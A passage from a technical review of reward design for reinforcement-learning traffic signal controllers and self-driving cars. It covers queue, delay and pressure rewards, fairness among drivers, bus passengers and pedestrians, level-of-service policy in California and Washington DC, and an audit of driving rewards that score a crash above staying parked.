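In light traffic, all the rewards except throughput performed similarly. At high demand, the controller trained on the best reward had about half the waiting time of the vehicle-actuated controller, a type common in the UK. The differences among the top few rewards are less certain because Cabrejas Egea and colleagues compared only one selected controller per reward, so a gap of a second or two could come from a lucky training run.

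Waiting time did badly as a reward even though the controllers were also tested on it. At high demand, the controller trained on waiting time left vehicles stopped for 26.3 seconds, compared with 15.0 for the one trained on average speed. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that waiting time is harder for this type of algorithm to learn from than a snapshot of speeds or queues because it depends on what happened at earlier steps.

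The rewards based on changes support the idea that learning was the problem. Let Q₀, Q₁, Q₂ and so on be the queue at successive decisions. If the reward is the fall in the queue from one decision to the next, the discounted total over a long run is:

Σ γᵗ(Qₜ − Qₜ₊₁) = Q₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗQₜ₊₁

The controller can't change the starting queue Q₀, so it can raise this total only by lowering the discounted sum of later queues, which is also how it would maximize the ordinary queue reward. The algebra is identical for delay, yet at high demand vehicles were stopped for 22.5 seconds under the controller trained on the change in delay, against 15.8 seconds under the one trained on delay itself. Since the two objectives rank controllers in the same way, the difference must come from the training. Seven earlier studies had used changes in delay or waiting time as a reward. The equivalence also requires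 discounting. If γ is 1, every queue between the first and the last cancels out, so a controller could let long queues build up during the day without lowering its total reward, provided the final queue was short.

Throughput has a different fault. Below the junction's capacity, every car that arrives eventually gets through, so almost any reasonable signal timing produces the same total. The reward may then differ between timings only because of how it is calculated. A decision to extend the current green lasts 0.6 seconds, so at most a car or two can pass before the next decision. A decision to change the lights covers the whole changeover and the next minimum green, so more cars can pass. Changing the lights constantly could therefore earn more reward per decision while wasting much of the junction's capacity. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would account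 for a waiting time of 28 seconds in light traffic.

Their discount factor, γ = 0.8 per decision, makes such effects stronger. After ten extensions, or six seconds, a reward counts for only 11 per cent of its original value, so the discounted sum is far from the undiscounted total in Zheng and colleagues' proof.

It is also surprising that average speed worked well here, because the same measure led cars to stop on the ramp in the highway merge. A signal can similarly hold a side street at red while the main road flows. The study reports only the average time stopped, so a few very long waits could go unnoticed.

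### Pressure as a rule and as a reward

Pressure is the queue on the roads leading into a junction minus the queue on the roads leading out of it. Max-pressure control is a fixed rule, with no learning, that gives a green light at each decision to the phase with the highest pressure. Suppose 12 northbound cars are waiting and 10 more are queuing on the road ahead of them, while 6 eastbound cars are waiting with an empty road ahead. Northbound pressure is 2 and eastbound pressure is 6, so the eastbound cars go, although their queue is shorter. The rule avoids sending cars where they would only have to wait again.

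Pravin Varaiya's 2013 article, which Al Rafi and colleagues cite for the rule, proves that max-pressure control is stable, meaning that it keeps queues from growing without limit whenever any signal timing could. It needs no forecast of how much traffic will arrive. The proof tracks the sum of the squared queue lengths. When a car moves from a queue of length q₁ to one of length q₂, half of that sum changes by about q₂ − q₁, which is the negative of the pressure. Serving the highest pressure therefore lowers the sum as fast as possible. If a fixed timing could serve all the traffic, max-pressure lowers the sum at least as fast as that timing would, so very long queues shrink on average. The full rule also accounts for how many cars turn each way and how quickly they can pass the lights.

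The proof assumes that roads can hold queues of any length, so its guarantee can fail when queues spill back. Stability is also a modest guarantee, because a queue that stays around 50 cars is as stable as one that stays around 5.

Some learned controllers, including PressLight, one of the two that Al Rafi and colleagues test, instead receive a higher reward when the pressure at their junction is lower. Varaiya's result does not cover them, because it concerns a rule that serves high pressure, not an objective of having low pressure. Pressure can be low even when queues are long. With 30 cars waiting upstream and 30 downstream, the pressure is zero, which scores better than 5 cars upstream and an empty road downstream. If the formula keeps the sign of the difference, a traffic jam downstream can even increase the controller's reward.

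Adding up the rewards of all the junctions does not solve this. Suppose 10 cars are waiting to enter the first of two junctions in a row and 20 are waiting between the two. The pressure is 10 − 20 = −10 at the first junction and 20 at the second, for a total of 10. The cars in the middle cancel out, so the total would still be 10 if there were 200 of them. Rewarding the fall in the sum of the squared queues would follow the reasoning of the proof more closely. The squared reward that Cabrejas Egea and colleagues tested instead adds up the queues before squaring, so it gives one queue of 10 the same score as two queues of 5. The sum of squares is 100 in the first case and 50 in the second.

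Max-pressure control can work well with poor sensors. When Al Rafi and colleagues limited the detectors to 20 metres at one simulated junction in Bullhead City, Arizona, the average travel time under a learned controller from Zheng and colleagues rose from 127 to 2,330 seconds. Under max-pressure, with the same limit, it was 122 seconds. In this test, the shorter range affected the learned controller's input but not its training reward. But max-pressure was less robust to random errors. With the heaviest noise at a junction in Cologne, the average travel time was 117 seconds under max-pressure and 63 under the learned controller.

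### Weights chosen by trial

Designers who combine several of these measures need to choose a weight for each. Zheng and colleagues chose theirs by cross-validation, trying different ratios and keeping the one that performed best on traffic held back for testing. None of the tuned combinations beat queue length alone, which gave 31.7 seconds. Adding the number of vehicles, for instance, raised this to 33.5 seconds.

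This procedure works because the designers already had average travel time as a measure for judging the weights. It can't help a city decide how much delay to accept for cleaner air, because travel time doesn't measure air quality. The city would need another way to choose its weights, and a simulator may not be able to calculate every quantity they apply to.

### Sim2Signal: when the real objective differs from the simulator's

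*Sim2Signal* is a benchmark that covers this situation and other differences between simulation and deployment. Al Rafi and colleagues train controllers in the CityFlow simulator, then test them in SUMO, a second simulator that stands in for the real world. They built ten networks from five locations in the United States, Germany and China, and adjusted the two simulators until controllers performed similarly in both. They could then change one thing at a time, including the objective.

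A controller trains on its usual reward, but the test scores it on a hidden objective:

R = −Σ wᵢφᵢ

Each φᵢ is a quantity to be minimized, such as queue length or carbon dioxide emissions, divided by a fixed number to make the quantities comparable, and each wᵢ is its weight. One of the four versions uses only ordinary traffic measures, with weights of 1.0 for queue length, 1.0 for delay and 0.5 for waiting time. Each of the other three gives a weight of 2.0 to emissions, safety or fairness, and a smaller weight to queues. Al Rafi and colleagues chose these values to make an unfamiliar quantity dominate, not to represent any agency's priorities.

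CityFlow can't calculate emissions or the safety measure. A controller that trains there can improve them only through related quantities, such as the number of stops. It also receives no step-by-step feedback on the hidden objective; each test run in SUMO produces one total score.

Al Rafi and colleagues found no existing method for this problem, so they built three from standard components. The first, reward inference, trains a set of simple controllers, each on a single cost, and runs them in SUMO. It then uses regression to estimate the hidden weights from the controllers' total scores, and trains a new controller in CityFlow with those weights. The second, multi-objective reinforcement learning, trains controllers for a fixed grid of weights and keeps the one that scores best in SUMO. The third, dynamic reward shaping, uses the results so far to choose which weights to try next.

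For comparison, Al Rafi and colleagues also trained a "reward oracle" directly on the hidden objective in SUMO. The oracle shows what a controller can achieve with the right reward, though it is not necessarily the best possible controller. The unmodified controllers fell short of it on every network and with every hidden objective. Reward inference typically reduced the shortfall, while the other two methods typically increased it. In some cases the best of the three methods matched the oracle. Al Rafi and colleagues don't combine the results into an overall percentage, because the scale of the hidden objective depends on the size of the network and its traffic.

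Reward inference has an advantage in this comparison because it keeps the original controller among its candidates, so it can never do worse than making no change. The other two methods have to choose from the new controllers they trained. With the same fallback, they could not have done worse than the original controller either, so the results don't clearly show that estimating the weights is the better approach. Each result also comes from a single training run.

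The safety version shows how much the results vary. It counts a conflict whenever a car would hit the car in front within 1.5 seconds if both kept their present speeds, with at most one conflict per vehicle. These are the conflicts per hour of traffic for PressLight at two single junctions.

| Method | Tempe | Bullhead City |
|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 259 | 160 |
| Reward inference | 259 | 89 |
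| Multi-objective reinforcement learning | 467 | 172 |
| Dynamic reward shaping | 365 | 155 |
| Reward oracle | 173 | 64 |

In Tempe, reward inference found no better controller than the original and kept it. In Bullhead City, it removed about three-quarters of the conflicts in excess of the oracle's, but the average queue grew from 4.7 to 6.5 vehicles. The oracle cut the average queue to 2.0, so reducing conflicts there did not require longer queues.

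At the junction in Cologne, reward inference cut conflicts from 1,292 to 10, but average travel time rose from 57 to 364 seconds and the number of vehicles that got through in an hour fell from 1,995 to 1,025. Reward inference keeps the original controller unless another scores higher, so the new controller must have scored higher on the hidden objective. This is probably because time-to-collision depends on how fast one car is approaching another, and cars standing in a jam aren't approaching each other. The weight of 0.5 on queue length was too small to prevent the jam.

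Al Rafi and colleagues had already corrected a similar fault in their fairness objective. It originally gave a gridlocked junction a better score than a fair one because traffic on every approach was equally stuck, so they added a penalty for waiting time. Their safety objective has no such penalty.

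## Whose delay counts: drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians

A traffic signal can't give everyone a green light at once, so shortening one person's wait usually lengthens somebody else's. When a controller minimizes delay, the result depends on whose delay the designer includes and how the designer combines the waits, even if every wait is measured accurately.

### Four measures at one junction

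Suppose ten cars carrying 12 people are waiting on a main road, a bus carrying 50 people is waiting on a side street, and three pedestrians are waiting to cross. The cars and the bus have just arrived, but the pedestrians have waited 40 seconds. The cars need 20 seconds of green, the bus 10 and the pedestrians 20, and only one group can go at a time. For simplicity, each group's wait ends when its green begins.

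The table compares four timings. Vehicle delay is the total wait of the 11 vehicles, person delay is the total wait of all 65 people, and the spread is the longest wait minus the shortest. All figures are in seconds.

| Order | Cars wait | Bus waits | Pedestrians wait | Vehicle delay | Person delay | Longest wait | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, bus, pedestrians | 0 | 20 | 70 | 20 | 1,210 | 70 | 70 |
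| Bus, cars, pedestrians | 10 | 0 | 70 | 100 | 330 | 70 | 70 |
| Pedestrians, bus, cars | 30 | 20 | 40 | 320 | 1,480 | 40 | 20 |
| Pedestrians, 10 seconds of red for all, bus, cars | 40 | 30 | 40 | 430 | 2,100 | 40 | 10 |

Vehicle delay is lowest when the cars go first. This metric excludes pedestrians and gives each bus passenger one-fiftieth of the weight of a driver alone in a car. Person delay is lowest when the bus goes first, but the pedestrians then wait 70 seconds because three people add little to the total. Letting them cross first minimizes the longest wait but delays 62 other people.

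The timing with the smallest spread in waits includes ten seconds of red for everyone, which nobody would want. It makes the waits more equal by delaying the people who would have waited least. A designer who penalizes inequality therefore also needs to penalize delay. Al Rafi and colleagues added such a penalty after gridlock scored well on their fairness objective.

The National Academies' *Performance Measure Selection*, a chapter of a US guidebook on managing signals, advises agencies to decide which users have priority before choosing measures. If vehicle throughput comes first, the guidebook suggests tracking how many cars on the major street arrive on green, rather than pedestrian delay. It also lists separate delay measures for vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles. A controller that optimizes a single number must weight these measures against each other, though an engineer can compare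 them without doing so.

### How a car can wait forever

Starvation occurs when a controller keeps one group at red indefinitely because serving it never improves the objective. Suppose the reward each second is minus the number of waiting cars, with a discount factor of 0.95 per second. One car is waiting on a side street, and serving it would hold four main-road cars for 10 seconds. If the car never moves, its discounted cost is:

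1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20

Holding the four cars costs:

4 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰)/0.05 ≈ 32

Serving the side street would raise the reward by at most 20 and lower it by 32, so the controller leaves the car at red. The calculation is the same an hour later, because the reward depends on how many cars are waiting and not on how long they have waited. As long as the main road stays busy, the controller never serves the car while it waits alone. If a second car joins it, the possible gain rises to 40, which is more than 32, and both can go.

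More generally, suppose m cars are waiting on the side street and serving them would hold n cars for T seconds. With a discount factor of γ per second, serving them is worthwhile only if:

m > n(1 − γᵀ)

For a 10-second hold and γ = 0.95, the side street needs at least 40 per cent as many cars as the main road to get a green light. With γ = 0.99 it needs about 10 per cent, so a single car can interrupt ten. Without discounting, the penalty for never serving a car grows without limit, so even one car is eventually worth serving. Designers often treat the discount factor as a technical setting, but it affects how the signal treats smaller groups of road users.

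A guarantee that queues stay short, such as the stability guarantee of max-pressure control, doesn't prevent starvation either. A single car could wait forever without violating it, because the queue would have a length of one.

### Adding pedestrians to the reward

Pedestrians can easily be left waiting too long, because giving them time to cross often means stopping all the traffic. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* tested 30 rewards at a simulated junction in Greater Manchester where one signal stage stops every vehicle and opens all four crossings. As in the vehicle-only comparison by Cabrejas Egea and colleagues, the results are for the best of ten controllers trained with each reward, at the same levels of vehicle demand. The table shows some of the average waits in seconds. Vehicles and pedestrians are weighted equally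 unless it gives another weight.

| Reward or controller | Vehicles, normal demand | Pedestrians, normal demand | Vehicles, highest demand | Pedestrians, highest demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 6.4 | 849.5 | 14.4 | 849.5 |
| Delay, 95 per cent of weight on pedestrians | 7.9 | 26.2 | 21.0 | 47.3 |
| Queue length | 7.9 | 16.5 | 19.8 | 17.9 |
| Throughput | 18.7 | 23.6 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| Throughput, 95 per cent of weight on pedestrians | 26.3 | 101.1 | 74.1 | 74.5 |
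| Conventional: vehicle-actuated | 10.6 | 38.4 | 38.1 | 56.3 |

In normal traffic, vehicles waited least under the plain delay reward, but pedestrians waited an average of 14 minutes. Each run lasted 30 minutes, so pedestrians who arrived at a steady rate and never got a green light would have waited about 15 minutes on average. The researchers say this controller rarely, if ever, gave pedestrians a green light.

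The two terms had equal weights but did not treat people equally. The vehicle term added up the delay of every vehicle, while a crowd waiting at the kerb counted no more than one person would, because the sensors couldn't count pedestrians.

Serving pedestrians delayed drivers only slightly. Compared with the delay reward, the queue reward added 1.5 seconds to the average vehicle's wait in normal traffic and 5.4 seconds at the highest demand, and it cut the average pedestrian's wait by almost 14 minutes. Both groups also waited less under the queue reward than under the vehicle-actuated controller.

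A larger weight doesn't always help the people it favours. With the throughput reward, raising the pedestrians' share of the weight from 50 to 95 per cent increased their wait in normal traffic from 24 to 101 seconds. Throughput also performed badly as a reward in the vehicle-only comparison by Cabrejas Egea and colleagues, so poor learning is a likely cause. A city that sets such a weight by policy would still have to check the waits that the trained controller produces.

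The experiment left out cyclists and did not count bus passengers. The researchers suggest that future work weight vehicles by their expected number of passengers.

### Fairness between vehicles

Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, tried to prevent starvation at junctions without traffic lights. They simulated 18 junctions in Colorado Springs with a mixture of human drivers and robot vehicles. Within 30 metres of a junction, each robot vehicle decides whether to stop or go, which also controls the human drivers behind it. Its reward favours clearing its own queue, with one penalty for entering when vehicles on conflicting paths are close and another for unequal queues:

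penalty = 0.2 × (1/8) Σ (qᵢ − q̄)²

Here qᵢ is the scaled queue on one of the eight approaches and q̄ is their average. Islam and Li measured starvation as the longest continuous period in which the average wait on any approach exceeded 60 seconds. With conventional signals, starvation lasted for the entire 500-second measurement window, yet the average wait across all vehicles was only 7.1 seconds, so an engineer who looked only at the overall average would have missed the starved approach.

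When robot vehicles made up 90 per cent of traffic, the longest period of starvation was 375 seconds under an earlier learned controller and 140 seconds under the new one. Under the new controller, 99 per cent of vehicles waited less than 61 seconds, down from 128, and the average wait fell by a third to 3.7 seconds. When Islam and Li also routed robot vehicles towards junctions that had too few of them, the longest period of starvation fell to 70 seconds and the average wait to 3.3 seconds.

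Fairness and efficiency improved together, but the experiment doesn't show that the fairness penalty was responsible. The new controller also receives information about conflicting traffic that the earlier one lacked, and no run removes only the fairness penalty. The penalty is also small. If the queues are scaled between 0 and 1, their variance can't exceed 0.25, so the fairness penalty can't exceed 0.05, compared with a penalty of 1 for an unsafe attempt to enter the junction.

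The penalty compares approaches without counting the people on them. A bus adds no more to a queue than a car of the same length, however many passengers it carries. The simulation also has no pedestrians, who would find it harder to cross where no signal stops the traffic.

*FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tests two changes to SCOOT and SCATS, adaptive signal systems that together run more than 60,000 junctions. Both systems give more green time to the phase with the highest degree of saturation, which is the share of its green time that traffic uses. Because the details are trade secrets, Riehl and colleagues built a simplified version of both systems and simulated it at five junctions in Esslingen, Germany.

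One change takes account of how long vehicles on the opposing roads have waited. The busiest phase's green time changes by:

λ[αD − (1 − α)(eᴺ − 1)]

D is the difference in saturation between phases, N is the highest cumulative waiting time on any opposing road, and λ and α are tuned constants. The exponential makes long waits count much more than short ones. But the published update rule can't shorten the busiest phase's green time, so the penalty can only stop it from growing.

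The other change helps a vehicle that has just missed its green and would face a long red. The controller ends the current green a few seconds early, gives that time to the waiting vehicle's phase, and returns it to the shortened phase in the next cycle.

Riehl and colleagues measured fairness in several ways, including the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every vehicle has the same delay and approaches 1 when a few vehicles have nearly all the delay. They averaged the results over 20 simulated runs.

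| Controller | Gini coefficient | Longest delay (s) | Average delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SCOOT/SCATS | 0.509 | 878 | 127 |
| With waiting times | 0.499 | 852 | 114 |
| With early end of green | 0.496 | 808 | 129 |
| Max-pressure | 0.577 | 1,247 | 145 |
| Fixed timings | 0.641 | 2,677 | 325 |

These figures suggest that including waiting times improved both fairness and efficiency, though the gains in fairness are small. The longest delay fell by 26 seconds, while its standard deviation between runs was about 300 seconds.

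A separate breakdown in the same paper shows longer delays instead. Under the standard controller, the average delay was 135 seconds for vehicles from the main road and 141 seconds for those from side roads. With the controller that included waiting times, these rose to 143 and 144 seconds. If the two groups cover all the vehicles, these figures are inconsistent with the overall average of 127 seconds, which is lower than both. So it's unclear whether making delays fairer reduced efficiency. Riehl and colleagues also tuned the controllers to minimize average delay, so the results don't show how much more fairness a city could get by accepting a longer average delay.

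The simulation included 11 bus lines, but the measures count delay per vehicle. Riehl and colleagues acknowledge that the measures don't capture mode of transport, trip purpose, or differences in people's social circumstances. Two drivers with equal delays count as equally treated even if one is late for a hospital appointment.

### Counting people instead of vehicles

Zhang and colleagues count delayed people directly in the reward. At each step, their controller loses one point for every occupant of a car or bus moving at less than 5 km/h and one for every pedestrian waiting to cross. It coordinates three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne. They tested it in seven simulated scenarios, six of them with pedestrians, and ran each 20 times.

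The controller had the lowest total person delay and the lowest average delay per vehicle in every scenario, so counting people didn't appear to harm drivers. Compared with the best competing method outside its own family of designs, it reduced total person delay by 2.75 per cent in nearly saturated traffic and by up to 19.6 per cent in the scenario without pedestrians. But none of the comparisons changes only the reward, so the effect of counting people is hard to separate from that of a better learning method.

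Pedestrians did less well. In all six scenarios that included them, at least one other controller gave them a shorter average wait. In off-peak traffic, they waited 77 seconds under the new controller and 46 seconds under CMRM, another learned controller, but CMRM delayed vehicles by 156 seconds instead of 98. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the much larger number of people in vehicles. The new controller gives each person the same weight, so it favors the much larger group when the two groups' interests conflict.

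Whether that is equitable depends on the definition of equity. Valuing every second of every person's time equally is one form of equality, but it doesn't produce equal waits or protect the person who waits longest. Average delays for drivers and pedestrians are also hard to compare, because a driver's delay can build up over three junctions while a pedestrian may use only one crossing.

The controller's input includes the exact number of people in each vehicle, which a city would have to estimate. Zhang and colleagues include cyclists in their description of the street's users but not in the simulated traffic, so cyclists' delay is not counted.

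### Level of service

Traffic engineers were using vehicle delay to judge streets long before anyone trained a controller on these measures. In the United States, they grade roads from A to F for "level of service", as defined in the *Highway Capacity Manual*. McCahill explains in *Moving from LOS to VMT is more complicated than it might seem* that the grade for a signalized junction depends on average delay, with more than 80 seconds earning an F. On highways, the grade depends on traffic density.

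Because the grade depends on average delay per vehicle, a change can lower the grade while saving people time overall. Suppose 980 cars and 20 buses pass through a junction in an hour, with an average delay of 75 seconds. A new bus lane saves each bus 60 seconds but delays each car by another 10. The average delay rises by 8.6 seconds to 83.6, so the junction gets an F. If each bus carries 50 people and each car carries 1.2 on average, the change saves bus passengers a total of 60,000 seconds and adds 11,760 seconds of delay for people in cars.

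The grade also influences what gets built. Local governments typically check whether a development would push nearby junctions below a set level of service. Flats in a busy city centre are likely to fail because the junctions are already crowded, while the same flats on the edge of town may pass even though their residents will drive further. McCahill reports that California recognized in its rules that efforts to improve level of service usually led to more driving, discouraged improvements for other kinds of travel, and made urban development harder.

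Engineers have practical reasons for keeping the measure. It is simple, and they still need some measure of delay to time a signal or estimate how a development will affect traffic. McCahill compares using the measure to taking a patient's temperature, which can reveal a problem without identifying the treatment. He doubts that any single measure could replace it in all its uses.

Senate Bill 743, passed in 2013, ended California's requirement to count traffic delay as an environmental impact under the California Environmental Quality Act. The state instead recommended using vehicle miles travelled, the total distance that vehicles cover. Caltrans, the state's transport department, says this total is a better guide to carbon emissions and air pollution than the traffic in any one area.

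Vehicle miles travelled is a useful measure for deciding where to build homes, but it would be a poor objective for a traffic signal. A car that waits ten minutes at a red light drives no further than one that passes on green, so signal timing barely changes the measure.

The law also left other uses of level of service alone. According to *California Senate Bill 743*, a guide by the transport consultancy Fehr & Peers, local governments can still use it to decide how large roads should be and to calculate the fees developers pay towards them. In *SB 743 Implementation by Local Governments for Land Use Projects*, Volker, Hosseinzade and Handy (2023) studied 274 Californian jurisdictions and found that they uniformly continued to use level of service outside environmental reviews, though sometimes in less thorough and less expensive analyses. In survey results that Caltrans summarizes, 83 per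 cent of responding jurisdictions still required a level-of-service analysis when permitting individual projects.

California changed the official measure for one legal purpose, but local engineers still apply the same objective to their streets. A developer there may therefore have to satisfy two measures that favour different projects.

The District of Columbia's law, *Multimodal metrics of effectiveness*, covers more decisions. It bars the District's transport department from using automobile delay as the primary metric for planning and designing transport projects, choosing street improvements, or assessing how new development affects traffic. The ban includes level of service, vehicle throughput and congestion. The department must instead establish measures covering pedestrians and disabled access, bicycles, public transport, speed management, freight and safety. Automobile delay can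 remain a secondary measure, and the law sets no rule for weighing the others against each other.

NACTO's *Performance Measures*, guidance from an association of US city transport officials, reports that Chicago's 2013 street design manual recommends no minimum level of service for vehicles and limits pedestrian delay to 60 seconds. Average pedestrian waits under Zhang and colleagues' controller exceeded that limit in five of the six scenarios with pedestrians.

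NACTO considers person delay better than level of service but still incomplete, because it measures a street only by how well people move through it. A street with little delay may have no shops, shade or places to rest. Measures of delay also exclude people who aren't travelling, such as someone sitting on a bench beside the junction.

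## Self-driving cars: reward functions that prefer a crash to staying parked

A badly weighted reward is more dangerous in a car than in a traffic signal, where it mostly wastes people's time. Anyone who writes a reward for driving decides how much progress justifies a given risk of a crash, often without calculating it. In an audit first posted in 2021, Knox and colleagues calculated this tradeoff for published rewards. Most of the rewards they could test gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway through its trip than to one that never leaves its parking space.

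### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. These were all the ones they found at the top robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from venues that specialize in driving. They studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a run, so they relied mostly on writing to the authors.

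They then developed eight checks, most of which need only the reward's formula and some arithmetic.

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | Yes in 13 of 19 |
| Preference order | Does it rank two trips as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How often can the car crash before staying parked scores higher? | All 9 accepted more crashes than the estimate for a drunk 16–17-year-old |
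| Loopholes | Do trained controllers earn reward through bad behaviour? | No catastrophic cases, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward ignore an outcome that matters? | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same outcome? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the trained car drove well? | Yes for all 8 groups that described their process |
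| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the problem? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues treat a failure on any of the first four checks as a fault in the reward, and a failure on the others as a warning. Redundancy, for example, can be hard to avoid: a reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs counts a dented bumper twice, but each term also covers harm that the other misses. They suspect that the rewards lack catastrophic loopholes because designers found and removed them through trial and error.

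### A crash compared with a parked car

*How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Knox, 2024) illustrates the preference check with a car that earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and then loses 1 point in a crash. Its total is +3, so crashing scores higher than staying parked, which earns 0. Several published reward functions have the same fault. The table shows five of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could test, with each paper's crash penalty and the total reward for three trips.

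| Reward | Crash penalty | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2017) | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Liang and colleagues (2018) | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Wang and colleagues (2020) | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Isele and colleagues (2018) | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Cai and colleagues (2019) | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

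Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced CARLA, a city-driving simulator that several of the other papers use. Their reward gives 1 point per metre of progress, and the penalty for wrecking the car is equal to losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. Liang and colleagues give the car points equal to its speed in km/h every tenth of a second, so at 60 km/h it makes up the penalty for hitting another vehicle in less than 0.2 seconds. The reward used by Wang and colleagues deducts 50 points for running out of time, the same as for a crash, and a parked car also loses points throughout for not moving at the desired speed.

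The crash total for Cai and colleagues, −2,342, is calculated from their formula. Knox and colleagues give −515.71, which leaves out the effect of speed, but their later risk figure is consistent with −2,342.

All five rewards give the highest score for arriving, so a controller that can drive safely scores better by arriving than by crashing. The fault matters when the controller can't drive safely, perhaps because of ice, a failed sensor or incomplete training. Human drivers sometimes refuse to set out in severe weather, but under seven of the nine rewards, refusing would score worse than setting out and crashing halfway.

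To calculate some of these totals, Knox and colleagues had to assume a route of 1 km for several papers, though they expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same rankings. One of the seven reward functions comes from a racing video game, and they say it should not be judged by real-world safety standards. Another, by Toromanoff and colleagues, subtracts only 1 point for a crash, as much as the car can earn in a tenth of a second. But the training routes had no end, so a car that crashed also lost everything it would have earned afterwards. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, that future reward is worth up to 100 points, which is a stronger deterrent than the penalty alone but equals only ten seconds of good driving.

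### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward function can rank arriving, staying parked and crashing in the right order and still favour driving when a crash is too likely. Knox gives the example of a reward of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that arrives on 90 per cent of its trips and crashes on the rest averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so driving scores higher than staying parked, even though few people would ride in a car that crashes on one trip in ten.

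To measure the accepted risk, Knox and colleagues look for the probability p of arriving at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. They call it the indifference point. If G is the total reward for a trip:

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Rearranging this gives the number of successful trips per crash:

p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(parked)]

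The car also covers half the route on the trip that ends in a crash, so it travels p/(1 − p) + 0.5 route lengths per crash.

Suppose a 1 km trip earns 1,000 points, spread evenly along the route, and staying parked earns 0. With a collision penalty of 100, a halfway crash scores 500 − 100 = 400, so driving scores higher than parking however often the car crashes. With a penalty of 10,000, a halfway crash scores −9,500, and driving and parking score the same on average if the car completes 9,500/10,500, or about 90.5%, of its trips. That is 9.5 completed trips per crash, or one crash every 10 km once the unfinished half-trip is included. Driving scores higher than parking if the car crashes any less often than that.

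For any penalty C above 500, the same calculation gives:

distance per crash = (C − 500)/1,000 + 0.5 = C/1,000 km

The car earns 1 point per metre, or 1,000 per kilometre, so it breaks even when it drives far enough between crashes to earn back the penalty. To require at least 500,000 km per crash, the designer needs a penalty of 500 million points. A penalty that large is easier to judge in money. If a kilometre of travel is worth one dollar to the passenger, the penalty prices an average crash at 500,000 dollars.

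A penalty for waiting raises the crash rate at which driving scores as well as staying parked. If the parked car in the example loses 500 points while it waits, the break-even distance falls from 10 km per crash to 6.5 km. Isele and colleagues, whose car has to cross a junction, subtract 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds. With a 20-second limit, driving breaks even at one crash per 0.11 km. If everything else stays the same, the 60-second limit they use for junctions with blocked views lowers that distance to about 0.05 km, so the time limit chosen for training can double the break-even crash rate.

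The reward Cai and colleagues used for driving among pedestrians was the strictest of the nine. Under it, driving scores higher than staying parked if the car averages more than 1.02 km per crash. Knox and colleagues compared this threshold with US data on police-reported crashes. They estimated the risk for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the risk for that age group by 37. The threshold allows about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as that estimate.

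This comparison is rough, because a kilometre driven entirely in crowds or at junctions is more dangerous than an average kilometre of human driving, and many minor collisions are never reported to the police. But these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

These calculations leave out discounting, which would make a later crash count for less. At 60 km/h, a car reaches the halfway point of a 1 km trip in 30 seconds, or 300 steps of a tenth of a second. A discount factor of 0.99 per step reduces a penalty at that point to 5 per cent of its full value, as calculated at the start of the trip. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed about 3,200 points, instead of 500, for a halfway crash to score worse than staying parked.

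### Shaping and how to do it safely

The most common fault was reward shaping, which 13 of the 19 publications used. Their rewards encouraged cars to keep to the centre of the lane, steer straight, pass other vehicles or avoid changing lanes. One penalized having the turn signal on. These habits often go with good driving, but each can be wrong in some situations. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian is acting unpredictably. Jaritz and colleagues, who trained the car in the racing game, reported that it did not take the best line through the track because the reward kept it in the middle.

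Reward terms for real outcomes can also conflict with safety. A penalty for fuel use discourages accelerating, even when that would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues reply that saving fuel has value in itself, so any sacrifice made for it is worthwhile if the weights are correct. Staying in the centre of the lane has no value in itself, so giving up something else for it makes the trip worse. The distinction is sound, but it depends on correct weights, and the audit shows that weights can be far from correct.

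Designers can add hints without changing which policy is best by using potential-based shaping, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as the metres of the route covered so far. When the car moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to:

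Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the designer also sets the potential of every end state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the car started. The shaping therefore changes the expected score of every policy by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

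With γ = 1 and metres of progress towards the destination as the potential, a car has earned 500 extra points halfway through a 1 km trip. If it crashes there, it enters an end state with a potential of zero and loses all 500. A car that drives in circles loses as many points moving away from its destination as it gains moving towards it. A car that arrives also loses its 1,000 extra points, so the incentive to arrive must come from the true reward.

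If the designer forgets to set the potential of the end states to zero, the crashed car keeps its 500 points and the parked car has none. The progress term used by Dosovitskiy and colleagues works this way. It rewards the change in distance along the route, so driving in circles earns nothing, but it omits the final step of potential-based shaping, which subtracts the accumulated points when the episode ends. That omission is enough to make a crash score higher than staying parked.

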